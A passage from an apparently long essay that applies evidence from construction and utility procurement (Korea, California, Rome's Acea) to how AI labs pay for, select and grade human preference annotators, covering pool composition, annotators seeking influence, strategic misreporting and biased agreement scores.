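South Korea made nearly the opposite change. Until April 2016, its local governments awarded large construction contracts to the lowest bidder who passed a screening. The national government blamed this method for overruns and repeated renegotiation, and it also wanted to make the construction industry more profitable. From May 2016, contracts estimated at 30 billion won or more went to the bidder with the best combined score for quality and price. Bids close to the average got the highest price scores. Contracts between 10 and 30 billion won stayed under the old system, so they are a useful comparison group.

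Before the reform, winners of the larger contracts bid about 75% of the maximum price, six percentage points less than winners of the smaller ones. Afterwards, they bid more than winners of the smaller ones. With other differences between the contracts taken into account, the reform raised winning bids by about 7.5% of the maximum price, or 1.86 billion won on an average contract. It had no detectable effect on overruns or on how often the parties changed the contract.

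This is probably because Korea screened bidders both before and after the reform, so the higher price added little protection. But a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Overruns in the first year averaged only 0.4% of the maximum price but varied widely, and only about 150 of the 985 contracts in the price comparison were large enough for the new rule to apply. As in Turin, the data included no direct measure of the quality of the work.

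A lab that already tests applicants well should likewise expect to gain less from raising its pay rate. In the earlier example of careful and careless applicants, a good test cut the extra value of an expensive applicant's labels from $1.60 to $0.29.

### Paying for speed on California's highways

Neither Turin's rule nor the averaging part of Korea's directly rewarded firms for better work. California's highway department offers such a reward on some contracts through the A+B bidding described earlier. Suppose the charge for each day of work is $20,000. A firm that asks for $10 million and 100 days has a total of $12 million, so it loses to a firm that asks for $10.4 million and 70 days, whose total is $11.8 million.

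Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared California contracts awarded through A+B bidding between 2003 and 2008 with otherwise similar ones. Contractors finished the A+B projects 30% to 40% faster, and the benefit to commuters exceeded the extra cost of the contracts. The department did not assign A+B bidding at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of project it chose.

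Completion time is an easy kind of quality to buy because everyone can count days. After awarding a contract, a highway department can also charge the contractor for each day the work takes. By one estimate, a daily charge equal to 10% of the cost of traffic delays would produce a gain of $267,000 per contract. Bad luck would make a contractor's pay vary by only about $12,000, so the incentive adds little risk. Preference labels are much harder to reward this way. In the earlier example of performance pay based on 50 expert checks, luck alone made a careful annotator's pay vary by about $210 around an average of just under $200.

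### A utility that scored past work

Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water in and around Rome, scored its contractors on past work and used the scores to award new contracts, which is closer to what a lab would need. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the scheme from 2007 to 2017, using 8,974 audits of 73 contractors.

Acea began the scheme after several deadly accidents on its electricity works. Its engineers drew up a list of 136 items, such as whether workers had the right protective equipment and whether materials matched the contract. At each visit, inspectors marked an item as compliant or not, or skipped it if they couldn't check it. A typical audit covered about 34 items. Each item had a weight from 2 to 10, and a contractor's index was its weighted share of compliant items over the past 12 months. The award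 formula was

score = 0.75 × (1 − price/maximum price) + 0.25 × index

Under this formula, three points of compliance are worth as much as one point of discount. A contractor with a compliance index of 0.90 and a 22% discount scores 0.39, which beats the 0.375 scored by one with an index of 0.60 and a 30% discount.

The timing of the scheme suggests that contractors improved because their audit scores would affect future awards. Acea had audited its contractors for years, and its contracts included penalties, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were too slow. The new audits began in October 2007. Acea told contractors only that it was replacing paper forms with tablets, and compliance stayed between 20% and 30%. On 20 December it announced that the scores would affect future awards. Compliance then rose sharply, passing 80% before the first scoring auction in May 2010, and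 later settled at about 90%.

| Share of compliant items | Before the announcement | Before scoring auctions began | During scoring auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Personnel | 32% | 67% | 91% | 96% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| Underground works | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

Contractors also responded to the weights. The items with the highest weights were the most likely to fail an audit before the announcement and the most likely to pass afterwards, so contractors probably did not improve merely because they felt watched.

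No other utility used the same audits, so Acea's compliance can't be compared with that of other utilities. But Andreyanov and colleagues could compare blackouts, and Acea's became less frequent and shorter relative to those at other utilities. Its water service, which was not part of the scheme, did not improve.

They value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year and the safety gains at €3.5 million to €5.3 million. The second figure is much less reliable because it relies on an engineers' rule of thumb that one worker dies for every 200,000 to 300,000 small safety lapses.

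### Why quality rose but prices did not

Acea paid about the same as before, although better work normally costs more. Andreyanov and colleagues compared its auctions with those of other buyers of similar work. After the announcement, discounts at Acea rose by about 6% of the maximum price, then fell by about the same amount from early 2009. Over the whole period before scoring auctions began, the change was small and not statistically significant.

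Prices fell at first because firms were competing for a good record. Inspectors could audit only contractors that had work under way, so a firm needed to win contracts to raise its index. Once nearly all firms had a high index, they had less reason to bid low to get another audit.

The scoring auctions are harder to explain. A firm had already paid for the improvements behind its index before it bid, but a firm planning such an investment expects to earn it back. Andreyanov and colleagues show that if firms differ only in their costs, the same firm wins under either rule and makes the same overall profit, so the buyer pays for the improvement in the end.

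Their explanation is that firms also differ in quality. Suppose the maximum price is €100,000. One firm can do the job for €60,000 and has an index of 0.6, while a more careful firm needs €70,000 and has an index of 0.9. In a price-only auction, the cheaper firm can charge just under €70,000 and keep almost €10,000 as an information rent. Under Acea's formula, the careful firm's higher index is worth €10,000, so the two firms tie if both bid their costs, and the cheaper firm can no longer charge more than its cost without losing. If the careful firm wins, Acea pays about the same as in the price-only auction and gets better work.

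Andreyanov and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by using the bids from 34 scoring auctions in early 2011 to simulate price-only auctions with the same firms.

| Average for winning firms, as a share of the maximum price | Scoring auction | Simulated price-only auction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Information rent | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Discount | 26.8% | 27.0% |

Information rents were about 12% (€1,100 per contract) lower in the scoring auctions, which offset roughly half of the increase in cost. The remaining difference in discounts is too small to distinguish from chance. The simulation takes each firm's improved quality as given, so it doesn't show what the improvement cost the firms. The firms strongly opposed the scheme, evidently because they disliked paying for the improvement.

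This account is plausible but not settled. An earlier version of the study, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016), mainly credited a reduction in moral hazard. The newer explanation works best if cheap firms tend to do worse work. In slides for a talk, Andreyanov and colleagues asked the audience whether that was a sensible assumption. A lab has to make the same assumption about v(c), the average value of annotators with a given cost, before it adopts a price floor.

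New managers ended the scoring auctions in June 2011, after about a year and 36 auctions, partly because European procurement law lets public buyers score bids but restricts scoring the bidders themselves. Acea kept the audits and gave inspectors the power to stop work until a contractor fixed any major violation. Compliance stayed at about 90% for years afterwards. The audits therefore had to have consequences, but these did not always have to include a better chance of winning the next contract.

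### Who awards the quality scores

The law limits the scoring of bidders to prevent favouritism. An official who scores bidders can favour a friend or take a bribe, which is much harder when the lowest price wins automatically.

Acea tried to prevent bribery by choosing at random each week which sites to inspect, dividing its 12 auditors into random teams of three, and assigning the teams to sites at random. A contractor could not know whom to bribe, and an auditor who wanted to cheat would usually have had to persuade two unfamiliar partners. Auditors' pay and promotion did not depend on the scores they gave. Andreyanov and colleagues could not test for bribery directly, but inflated scores alone would not have reduced the number of blackouts.

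Fear of corruption can also lead to rules that are too rigid. Andreyanov and colleagues cite five recent studies of public procurement in different countries that all suggest officials have too little discretion. Those officials, like Acea's auditors, worked for the buyer, whereas a vendor's reviewers work for the seller and so have a more direct reason to give generous scores. A lab that wants to use quality scores when awarding contracts should choose the sample and the reviewers itself.

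Scores can also fail to distinguish between bidders even when there is no corruption. In screenings for contracts with Korea's central government, almost every qualified bidder got the highest possible score for everything except price, so a formula that combines such scores with price is in practice a price auction.

By 2011, Acea's index had moved some way in that direction, though for the better reason that nearly all the contractors had improved. Winning firms had an average index of 90, compared with 88 for all bidders. That difference was worth less than one point of discount, so the index now decided few awards. If a lab in the same position stopped checking because its checks no longer seemed useful, annotators could become careless again.

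### Applying Acea's method to labels

A lab could copy much of Acea's procedure by telling annotators in advance that hidden checks will affect their future work, showing each person their own score and the spread of everyone else's, and assigning reviewers at random. Acea's experience suggests that checking alone will do little if annotators don't know that the results affect them.

Acea's treatment of newcomers would need to change for a labelling platform. Acea used a contractor's own index only after seven audits within a year, and until then gave the contractor the average index of the bidders in that auction. This kept the scheme from shutting out new firms, but an annotator with a poor record could open a new account and start again with an average score.

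Seven audits also amount to about 240 scored items. At the rate assumed earlier of one check per hour of work, collecting that many would take all of Lambert's six-week contract, so many annotators would earn their own rating just as the work ended.

Acea's reward for quality would also be too small for preference labels. Under its formula, raising compliance from 25% to 90% counted as much as cutting the price by 22% of the maximum. Suppose a lab used the same formula with agreement with an expert as the index. On the earlier estimate for Anthropic's dataset, careful reading raises agreement only from 50% to 63%. That gain would count as much as a price cut of 4% of the maximum, or about $0.09 a label if the maximum is $2.00. In the earlier examples, careful reading added $1.00 to an annotator's costs. The lab would therefore have to give agreement a much larger weight, which would also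 give more weight to luck.

Acea's contractors could spread much of their spending over many jobs, because proper machinery and better management help with every later contract. Acea's managers thought most of the gains came from better management. An annotator can learn the instructions once but has to read every new pair of responses. Care therefore takes effort on every label, and a lab should expect to pay for it.

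Similar caution applies to the Turin results. A builder who has bid too low can ask for more money or finish late, and the authority will notice both. An annotator who has bid too low usually can't renegotiate the price, but can save effort by reading less. If the lab judged a price cut only by cost and delivery time, as Decarolis had to, it would see the saving but miss the loss in quality.

Acea's contractors improved what the auditors scored, and annotators probably would too. This focus did little harm at Acea because the scored items covered nearly everything that mattered, and delays and overruns, which were not scored, did not get worse. Inspectors can also usually agree on whether a worker is wearing a helmet, but two careful annotators can choose different responses without either being wrong. An annotator scored on agreement with an expert could therefore raise their score by guessing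 what the expert likes instead of reading more carefully.

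## How prices decide who supplies the labels

Unlike a road builder's politics, an annotator's values affect what the buyer gets. In the coin-toss model, they determine p, the chance that the annotator prefers a response after reading it properly. A change in pay changes who accepts the work, so it can change the average p even if every annotator reads every word.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups of 100 people each offer one hour of labelling. The lowest hourly pay that people would accept is spread evenly from $5 to $15 in group A and from $10 to $30 in group B. Every comparison is between a response of type X and an alternative. 30% of A and 70% of B prefer X, so the 200 people are evenly divided. Everyone is fully reliable and works at the same speed.

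A lab that needs 80 hours raises its rate until enough people accept. At $12 it gets 70 hours from A and 10 from B, and X wins 35% of the labels. The table compares this with other ways to buy 80 hours.

| How the lab buys | Hours from A | Hours from B | Labels for X | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate of $12 | 70 | 10 | 35% | $960 |
| Floor of $20, with a lottery | 53 | 27 | 43% | $1,600 |
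| Floor of $30, with a lottery | 40 | 40 | 50% | $2,400 |
| $9 for A and $18 for B | 40 | 40 | 50% | $1,080 |

The lottery helps because a higher rate brings in more of group B, but it is an expensive way to balance the pool. At $20, everyone in A still applies but only half of B does. Separate rates give an even split for less than half the cost of the $30 floor, because the lab doesn't have to pay A the rate B requires.

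Buying fewer hours makes the problem worse. A lab that needs only 50 hours can get them all from group A at $10, and X then wins 30% of the labels. Buying more labels from the same mix of people doesn't help either. A larger sample reduces the effect of random clicking, but here it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 35%.

Selection can also reverse the result. If 80% of group B preferred X, 55% of all 200 people would prefer X, but only 36% of the labels bought at $12 would favour it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the simplest form of RLHF, a model that can give one of two responses always gives the one with more support in the labels, even if the margin is tiny. A reversal would therefore make the model always give the less popular response. Labs normally penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which softens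 this effect.

### What labs disclose about their annotators

We can't tell how closely real labels resemble the example without knowing who makes them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, list missing information about annotators among the main gaps in existing datasets. One of the fuller disclosures from a leading lab, though now old, is a survey by Ouyang and colleagues (2022) of their contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It received 19 replies. About 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

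A few people can supply many labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, an average of about 1,470 each. The dataset doesn't record which annotator made which choice.

Researchers who want a broader group have had to recruit one deliberately. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. They recruited through Prolific, whose workers outside the United Kingdom and the United States are mostly in Europe and North America. To keep those workers from filling the study, they ran 33 national studies with quotas. The participants came from 75 countries, but they all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

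Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, to build a dataset called Community Alignment. They collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, but only 2,215 of those people belong to the subsets that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Neither project tested how a different rate would have changed the pool. The pilot described earlier offers people randomly chosen rates, so the lab could use it to measure this by also comparing how the people who accepted each rate judged contested questions.

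### How much background changes the labels

There is better evidence that people from different backgrounds prefer different responses. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by region, Mistral 7B came seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Llama 7B came seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences are due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

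They also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. Average satisfaction was generally lower when 100 American men chose than when 100 people from the whole American sample did. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than with a representative 100, but non-white participants, who had no say in the choice, were worse off. Even the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw.

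In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how differences between groups of raters carry through to trained models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings and probably describe odds rather than distances on the rating scale.

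The researchers then trained seven models on each group's ratings separately. Replacing men's ratings with women's lowered the toxicity of the models' responses by about 3.5 percentage points. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

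Those are the effects of replacing one group entirely with another. In the worked example, the $12 rate raises group A's share of the hours from 50% to 87.5%. If the effect on a model is proportional to the group's share, a 5-point difference between the groups would shift the model by about 2 points. The 40-point gap between groups A and B therefore represents unusually sharp disagreement.

People within the same group also disagree a lot. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, asking them to choose between responses written to express different values. In every country, substantial numbers leaned toward traditional values and substantial numbers toward secular ones. A lab that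 balances its annotators by country will still miss most of the variety within each country.

Some differences concern style rather than morals. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a language model to infer written rules from the choices of two groups in PRISM. One group seemed to want concise answers, while the other often wanted more detail. The rules inferred from one group predicted the other's choices poorly. However, the samples were only 30 and 80 comparisons, and the researchers had picked groups already known to differ.

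Other traits may depend little on who labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested whether annotators in Community Alignment favoured responses that agreed with a claim the user made in the prompt. In the English part of the data, the chosen response agreed with the claim more than the rejected one did in 16.5% of pairs, and less in 15.7%. The split was similarly even in the full dataset, most of which is in other languages.

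### Values or skill

A difference between two groups' labels could also mean that one group reads less carefully. As with a single annotator, the lab can't tell from the choices alone whether this is the cause, so it needs a separate estimate of η for each group. Repeated comparisons help because a person who consistently prefers X passes whether or not the lab agrees. Gold questions also work if both groups would give the same answer after careful reading.

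Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Before comparing groups, they removed 19 people who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. Among the remaining 104, the level of agreement within groups still differed by background. By one measure, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did; by two other measures, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Crude carelessness therefore can't explain all of the variation, although this screening would miss a person who skims at a normal pace.

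Screening can also change who remains in the pool. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in three age groups, but their final pool contained 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. A lab should compare its pool's make-up before and after screening, since a quality check could undo the balance the lab paid for.

Cai and Li face the same problem with unpaid users. They show users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and infer that users who often pick the stronger model's response are attentive. In its simplest form, the method assumes that attentive users would all pick the stronger model's response equally often. Where tastes differ, they suggest sorting users into clusters before estimating attention.

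### Who judges which comparison

A balanced pool of annotators can still produce unbalanced labels if different people judge different topics. Suppose a lab pays $90 an hour for legal comparisons and $20 for everything else. Lawyers will then judge most answers to questions such as whether to sue a landlord, even if the full pool looks like the general population.

In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how much these assignments can matter. They used the DICES dataset, in which 104 raters each judged all 350 conversations, to simulate a lab that could ask each rater about only three. Each conversation got three raters with a fixed gender mix. An algorithm used the raters' past judgments to assign each conversation to people likely to call it unsafe. The researchers then trained a small model on the chosen raters' real judgments.

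In one split of the data, the trained model's rate of flagging new conversations as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than that of models trained on assignments that ignored past judgments. In another split, it was only 5 points higher. Two designs based on a larger set of conversations gave differences of 9 and 6 points, though the 6-point difference could be due to chance. When the task was rating hazards in road videos, the algorithm could push scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

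The effect is real but very uneven, and it came from deliberately steering the assignments. A lab that only sets different rates for different topics would probably produce a weaker version. But pay also allows more selection than this experiment did, because it can decide who works and for how long. Liu, Guo and Conitzer fixed the number of judgments each person made, so someone who was equally strict about everything had the same total influence under any assignment. With pay, strict people as a group can end up doing more of the work.

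For the road videos, setting some assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments reduced the steering without reducing anyone's workload. A lab can do something similar by randomly assigning comparisons to qualified annotators instead of letting them pick.

### Annotators who work for influence

Some people may accept low pay because they want to change what the model says. The online textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy preferences", such as wanting a chatbot to refuse everyone a certain kind of content. Someone with strong preferences of this kind values influencing the model as well as the pay.

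In an auction, an annotator's wish to influence the model has the same effect as a lower cost. Suppose her time is worth $12 an hour to her and the chance to influence the model is worth $4. She would work for $8, so $8 is her honest bid in a second-price auction. She may also be very careful, because her influence depends on her labels passing the lab's checks.

In the worked example, suppose 40 campaigners who always prefer X offer to work for nothing. The lab then needs only 40 more hours, which group A supplies at $9. X wins 65% of the labels instead of 35%. The lab's bill falls from $960 to $720, so the purchase looks like a success on the usual measures. A $20 floor with a lottery would stop low offers from helping the campaigners and cut their share of the hours from 50% to 21%, but X would still win 55% of the labels.

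No one knows how many annotators would take a pay cut for influence. Most probably want the money, and they have little idea what they would be influencing because the buying lab's identity is kept strictly secret. The risk of attracting people who want influence is greater where labeling is unpaid. Kirk and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare models. But the volunteers also asked different questions, including many more about coding, so their motives may not explain the gap.

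Researchers have mostly studied a different manipulation, in which annotators misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard RLHF in effect scores a response by how often it would beat the alternatives. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, retold here with invented names. Jana cares only about a response's directness, and Karl cares only about its warmth. One response scores 1/2 on both. Another scores 3/4 for directness and 0 for warmth. If both annotators label honestly, the lab's model learns the first response, which gives them a total satisfaction of 1, compared with 3/4 for the second.

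Suppose Jana labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes directness. The first response then appears to give her 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so its apparent total falls to 1/2, and the second response wins with 3/4. Jana's real satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while Karl's falls from 1/2 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single dishonest annotator can almost completely ruin the result of one existing training method.

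In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use payments to remove the incentive to lie. They imagine groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a single model. Each group pays for the harm its report does to the others, a rule that extends the one in Vickrey's auction. Jana's lie leaves Karl worse off by 1/2, so she would pay 1/2 to gain 1/4 and would do better to tell the truth.

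Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless responses and one that wanted funny ones. A group gained by exaggerating its size or preferences when there were no charges, but with charges, honest reporting was best in every case they tried. Calculating the exact charges takes an extra training run for each participant, so a lab with 1,000 separate annotators would need 1,000 extra runs. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation but have weaker guarantees. The scheme also charges annotators, who expect the lab to pay them.

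Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments. They show that if a training method without payments makes honesty every annotator's best strategy, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators. With 50 annotators, that is 2%. The reason is a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

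Under extra assumptions, using medians can bring annotators close to honesty with a much smaller sacrifice. The lab estimates a separate reward model for each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature of a response. Suppose five annotators' weights on warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last person exaggerates to 100, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. The lab needs enough labels from each person to estimate these weights, and must know who supplied each label.

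None of this stops people from gaining influence by bidding low, because a campaigner can label honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the population. In the example with 40 campaigners, the campaigners and 12 of the 40 annotators from group A prefer X, so the median annotator favours X without anyone lying. Charges like those of Sun and colleagues would make annotators pay for harm to one another but not for harm to people who never took part. Limiting each person's hours and checking identities would be cheaper and more relevant.

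### Correcting the mix

Separate rates or auctions for each group deal with the cause directly. In the worked example they cost $1,080, or 12.5% more than the single rate. The lab has to know which groups matter and confirm who belongs to them, since a member of A could raise her pay from $9 to $18 by claiming to belong to B. Even country of residence can be difficult to confirm. Some PRISM participants appeared under unexpected countries, perhaps because their Prolific profiles were wrong or out of date.

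Unequal pay for the same work also raises objections, and many countries forbid it when it is based on sex or ethnicity, though employers commonly vary pay by country. Dividing the pool into many groups leaves fewer bidders in each, which raises information rents. Balancing the groups also doesn't remove selection within them. The members of B who accept $18 may have different values from those who would want $28, for example if they are more often out of work.

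A bid preference is a milder version of the same idea. The lab discounts one group's bids when it ranks them but pays the full amount. With a 5% preference for group B in the worked example, the lab would pay A about $11.79 and B about $12.41. It would get 68 hours from A and 12 from B, and X's share would rise only from 35% to 36%. To get 40 hours from each group, the lab would have to count B's bids at half their value.

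The 5% preference would reduce the lab's bill from $960 to $951, because the extra competition lets the lab pay group A less. Evidence from highway contracts suggests that a lab shouldn't count on this saving. California has given small firms a 5% preference on contracts that use only state money, but not on those with federal funding. Marion (2007), in *Are Bid Preferences Benign?*, found that the preference raised the state's costs by 3.8%, which he attributed to low-cost large firms bidding less often. Annotators in group A might likewise look for other work if they knew that the lab was discounting their rivals' bids.

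Reweighting leaves the purchase alone and corrects the labels afterwards. At $12, the lab could give each label from B seven times the weight of a label from A, and X's share would become 50%. It would still pay $960, but the result would now depend heavily on ten people. Its random error would be as large as that of only 35 hours divided equally between the groups:

1 / (0.5²/70 + 0.5²/10) = 35

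The lab could have bought those 35 hours for about $354 by paying A $6.75 an hour and B $13.50. Reweighting is therefore a poor plan for a new purchase, though it is useful for labels a lab already owns. It also gives extra weight to the labels of anyone who falsely claims to belong to the scarce group.

At $10 or less, nobody from group B takes part, so weighting the labels cannot recover their preferences. Language models are a doubtful substitute for the missing annotators. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content-moderation judgments with those of people from ten demographic groups. On three of its four datasets, the models consistently agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. If a lab used a model to imitate missing annotators, the imitation could be least accurate for the people whose labels the lab most needed.

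Reweighting and correcting for individual annotators both require records of who made each label. *BA-DPO* (2026), which estimates each annotator's biases and adjusts for them during training, recommends treating those estimates as personal data. It also notes that labels can show how annotators' biases differ but not which annotator is unbiased. If one group prefers longer answers than another, someone has to decide whether the first group likes them too much or the second too little.

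Kim and colleagues change how the lab combines labels. Their method aims to make a model give each response at a rate that at least partly reflects its share of support. In the ideal case, a model trained on the $12 labels would give X 35% of the time instead of never. The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, depending on the group's size. But it infers that size from the labels, so it can't detect that pay kept most of group B away.

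Recruiting a balanced pool of annotators also does little good if some never see a response they like. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model generated four candidate responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then trained models on simulated choices for particular values. Models trained with ordinary candidates expressed those values little more often than untrained models, while those trained with diverse candidates won around 70% to 90% of comparisons against untrained models. Changing the prompt costs almost nothing, so a lab should do it before paying more for a broader pool.

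### Whether written guidelines matter more

All of this assumes that annotators report their own preferences. Many labs instead give them long instructions, and annotators who follow a rule such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty" will choose the same response whatever their backgrounds. On this view, a lab should focus on the rules and hire whoever applies them reliably at the lowest price.

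The arithmetic supports this view when the rules are specific. In the worked example, the $12 rate moves X's share of the labels by 15 percentage points. If instructions settled four out of five comparisons identically for everyone, the shift across all comparisons would shrink to 3 points. Results from Ali and colleagues also suggest that technical decisions can matter more than who labels. Training on every rating instead of the majority rating improved results on toxicity by 8.4 percentage points, more than twice the effect of using women's ratings instead of men's.

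A lab can also consult the public directly about the rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec, its document on intended behaviour, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't. In a separate project, CoVal, OpenAI turned the values behind people's disagreements into written scoring guides, which predicted rankings that had not been used to write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained one model on principles drawn from public input and another on a standard set. The first model scored better on a test of social bias and equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

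But that last result also shows that it matters who writes the guidelines. They move part of the choice of values from thousands of annotators to the few people who write them, who may be no more representative. Guidelines also leave room for judgment. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same definitions of toxicity and the other qualities, yet people rating the same response gave different ratings in about 85% of cases, and the differences between groups remained. Their definitions were probably much shorter than a lab's instructions, so this is not a fair test of detailed guidelines.

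A lab could run that test itself by asking people from different groups to label the same contested comparisons, with and without its instructions. It would need about 390 labels from each group, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. If the instructions close the gap, the lab can buy from whichever group is cheaper without changing what the model learns from those comparisons. If they don't, the lab needs clearer rules or a more balanced pool.

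## How quality scores can treat disagreement as error

A lab that pays for a balanced pool of annotators can lose that balance when it grades their work. The usual grade is how often an annotator agrees with an expert. In Liu and colleagues' coin-toss model, that rate is (1 + κη)/2, so it depends both on how carefully the annotator reads (η) and on how closely their careful preferences match the expert's (κ).

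Suppose Lina reads every comparison carefully, but her values differ from the expert's and her κ is 0.2, so she agrees with the expert 60% of the time. Marcus's values are closer to the expert's, with a κ of 0.6, but he reads only half the comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest, so he agrees 65% of the time. A lab with a pass mark of 62% would drop Lina and keep Marcus, even though on close comparisons one careful label contains about as much information as four of his.

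If the expert chooses the response they favour 90% of the time and Lina always chooses the one she favours, a κ of 0.2 means that the two favour the same response in five out of eight comparisons, so Lina need not be eccentric.

### What agreement pay rewards

Reading a comparison instead of tossing a coin raises the chance of agreement by κ/2, which is 10 percentage points for Lina and 30 for Marcus. If careful reading adds $1.00 to the cost of a label, as in the earlier examples, the lab must pay Lina $10.00 per match to make reading worthwhile, but Marcus only $3.33. At any payment in between, Marcus starts reading while Lina stops, so her agreement falls to 50% and she becomes careless, as the lab already believed she was.

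Lina could instead learn to predict the expert's choice. That would raise her agreement with the expert to 90%, but it would give the lab only another copy of a judgement it already had.

A scoring auction has the same problem. A lab that doesn't know each person's κ has to assume one value for everybody, say 0.4. It would then infer a reliability of 0.50 for Lina and 0.75 for Marcus. The table shows how each fares under several mechanisms, with a label valued at $4η² as before.

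| | Lina | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reliability the lab infers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value of a label | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Value in the award formula | $1.00 | $2.25 |
| Chance of a bonus for 31 matches in 50 checks | 45% | 73% |
| Chance of passing that test four weeks in a row | 4% | 28% |

If both ask for $1.20 a label, Lina's score is −$0.20 and the lab won't hire her. A fixed-rate lottery treats her more fairly, but only if she passes the test to enter.

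### Why repeated buying makes the bias worse

If the lab starts with equal numbers of people like Marcus and people like Lina and dismisses everyone who fails the weekly test, after a month it has about seven like Marcus for every one like Lina. Judging people on their whole record makes the lab more confident in the wrong person, because a longer record removes most of the luck but none of the bias. After 500 checks, Lina has a 19% chance of averaging at least 62%, and Marcus has a 93% chance.

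The annotators who remain can also influence later checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to help choose gold questions. If that model was trained on labels from annotators who had already passed an agreement test, it may assign its highest confidence to questions on which those annotators agree, including questions where Lina would disagree. A lab that promotes its highest scorers to reviewers would create a similar feedback loop.

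Scoring annotators against the majority instead of an expert doesn't help minorities. Suppose a pool contains 80 people from one group and 20 from another, all of them certain of their choices. The groups agree on 70% of comparisons and choose opposite answers on the rest. A careful member of the larger group matches a randomly chosen colleague 94% of the time, and a careful member of the smaller group only 76%. Someone in the larger group could toss a coin on 40% of comparisons and still score as well as a careful member of the smaller one.

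If the lab then drops ten members of the smaller group, the scores of the other ten fall to 73%, even though they work the same way as before, because fewer colleagues share their views. The next round of cuts is therefore more likely to remove them too.

Taking a majority vote on each comparison has a milder effect, because everyone keeps their job. But where the groups differ, the smaller group's choice wins only 10% of votes among three randomly chosen annotators and 6% among five, despite having 20% support in the pool. With so few labels, the lab also can't tell whether a split reflects a real disagreement or a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that when two annotators outvote a third, the third may simply have misread the post.

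Nobody appears to have measured how much this bias compounds among real preference annotators. The calculations follow from the agreement formula. The effect would be small for a lab that checks annotators only once or buys labels on questions they rarely disagree about.

### What filtering removes

The evidence on a single round of filtering is better. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that recorded each person's answers and whether that person was a spammer, meaning someone whose work had failed quality checks. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was DICES, the set of chatbot safety ratings described earlier, with 19 spammers among 123 people. The other was a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, with 40 among 207.

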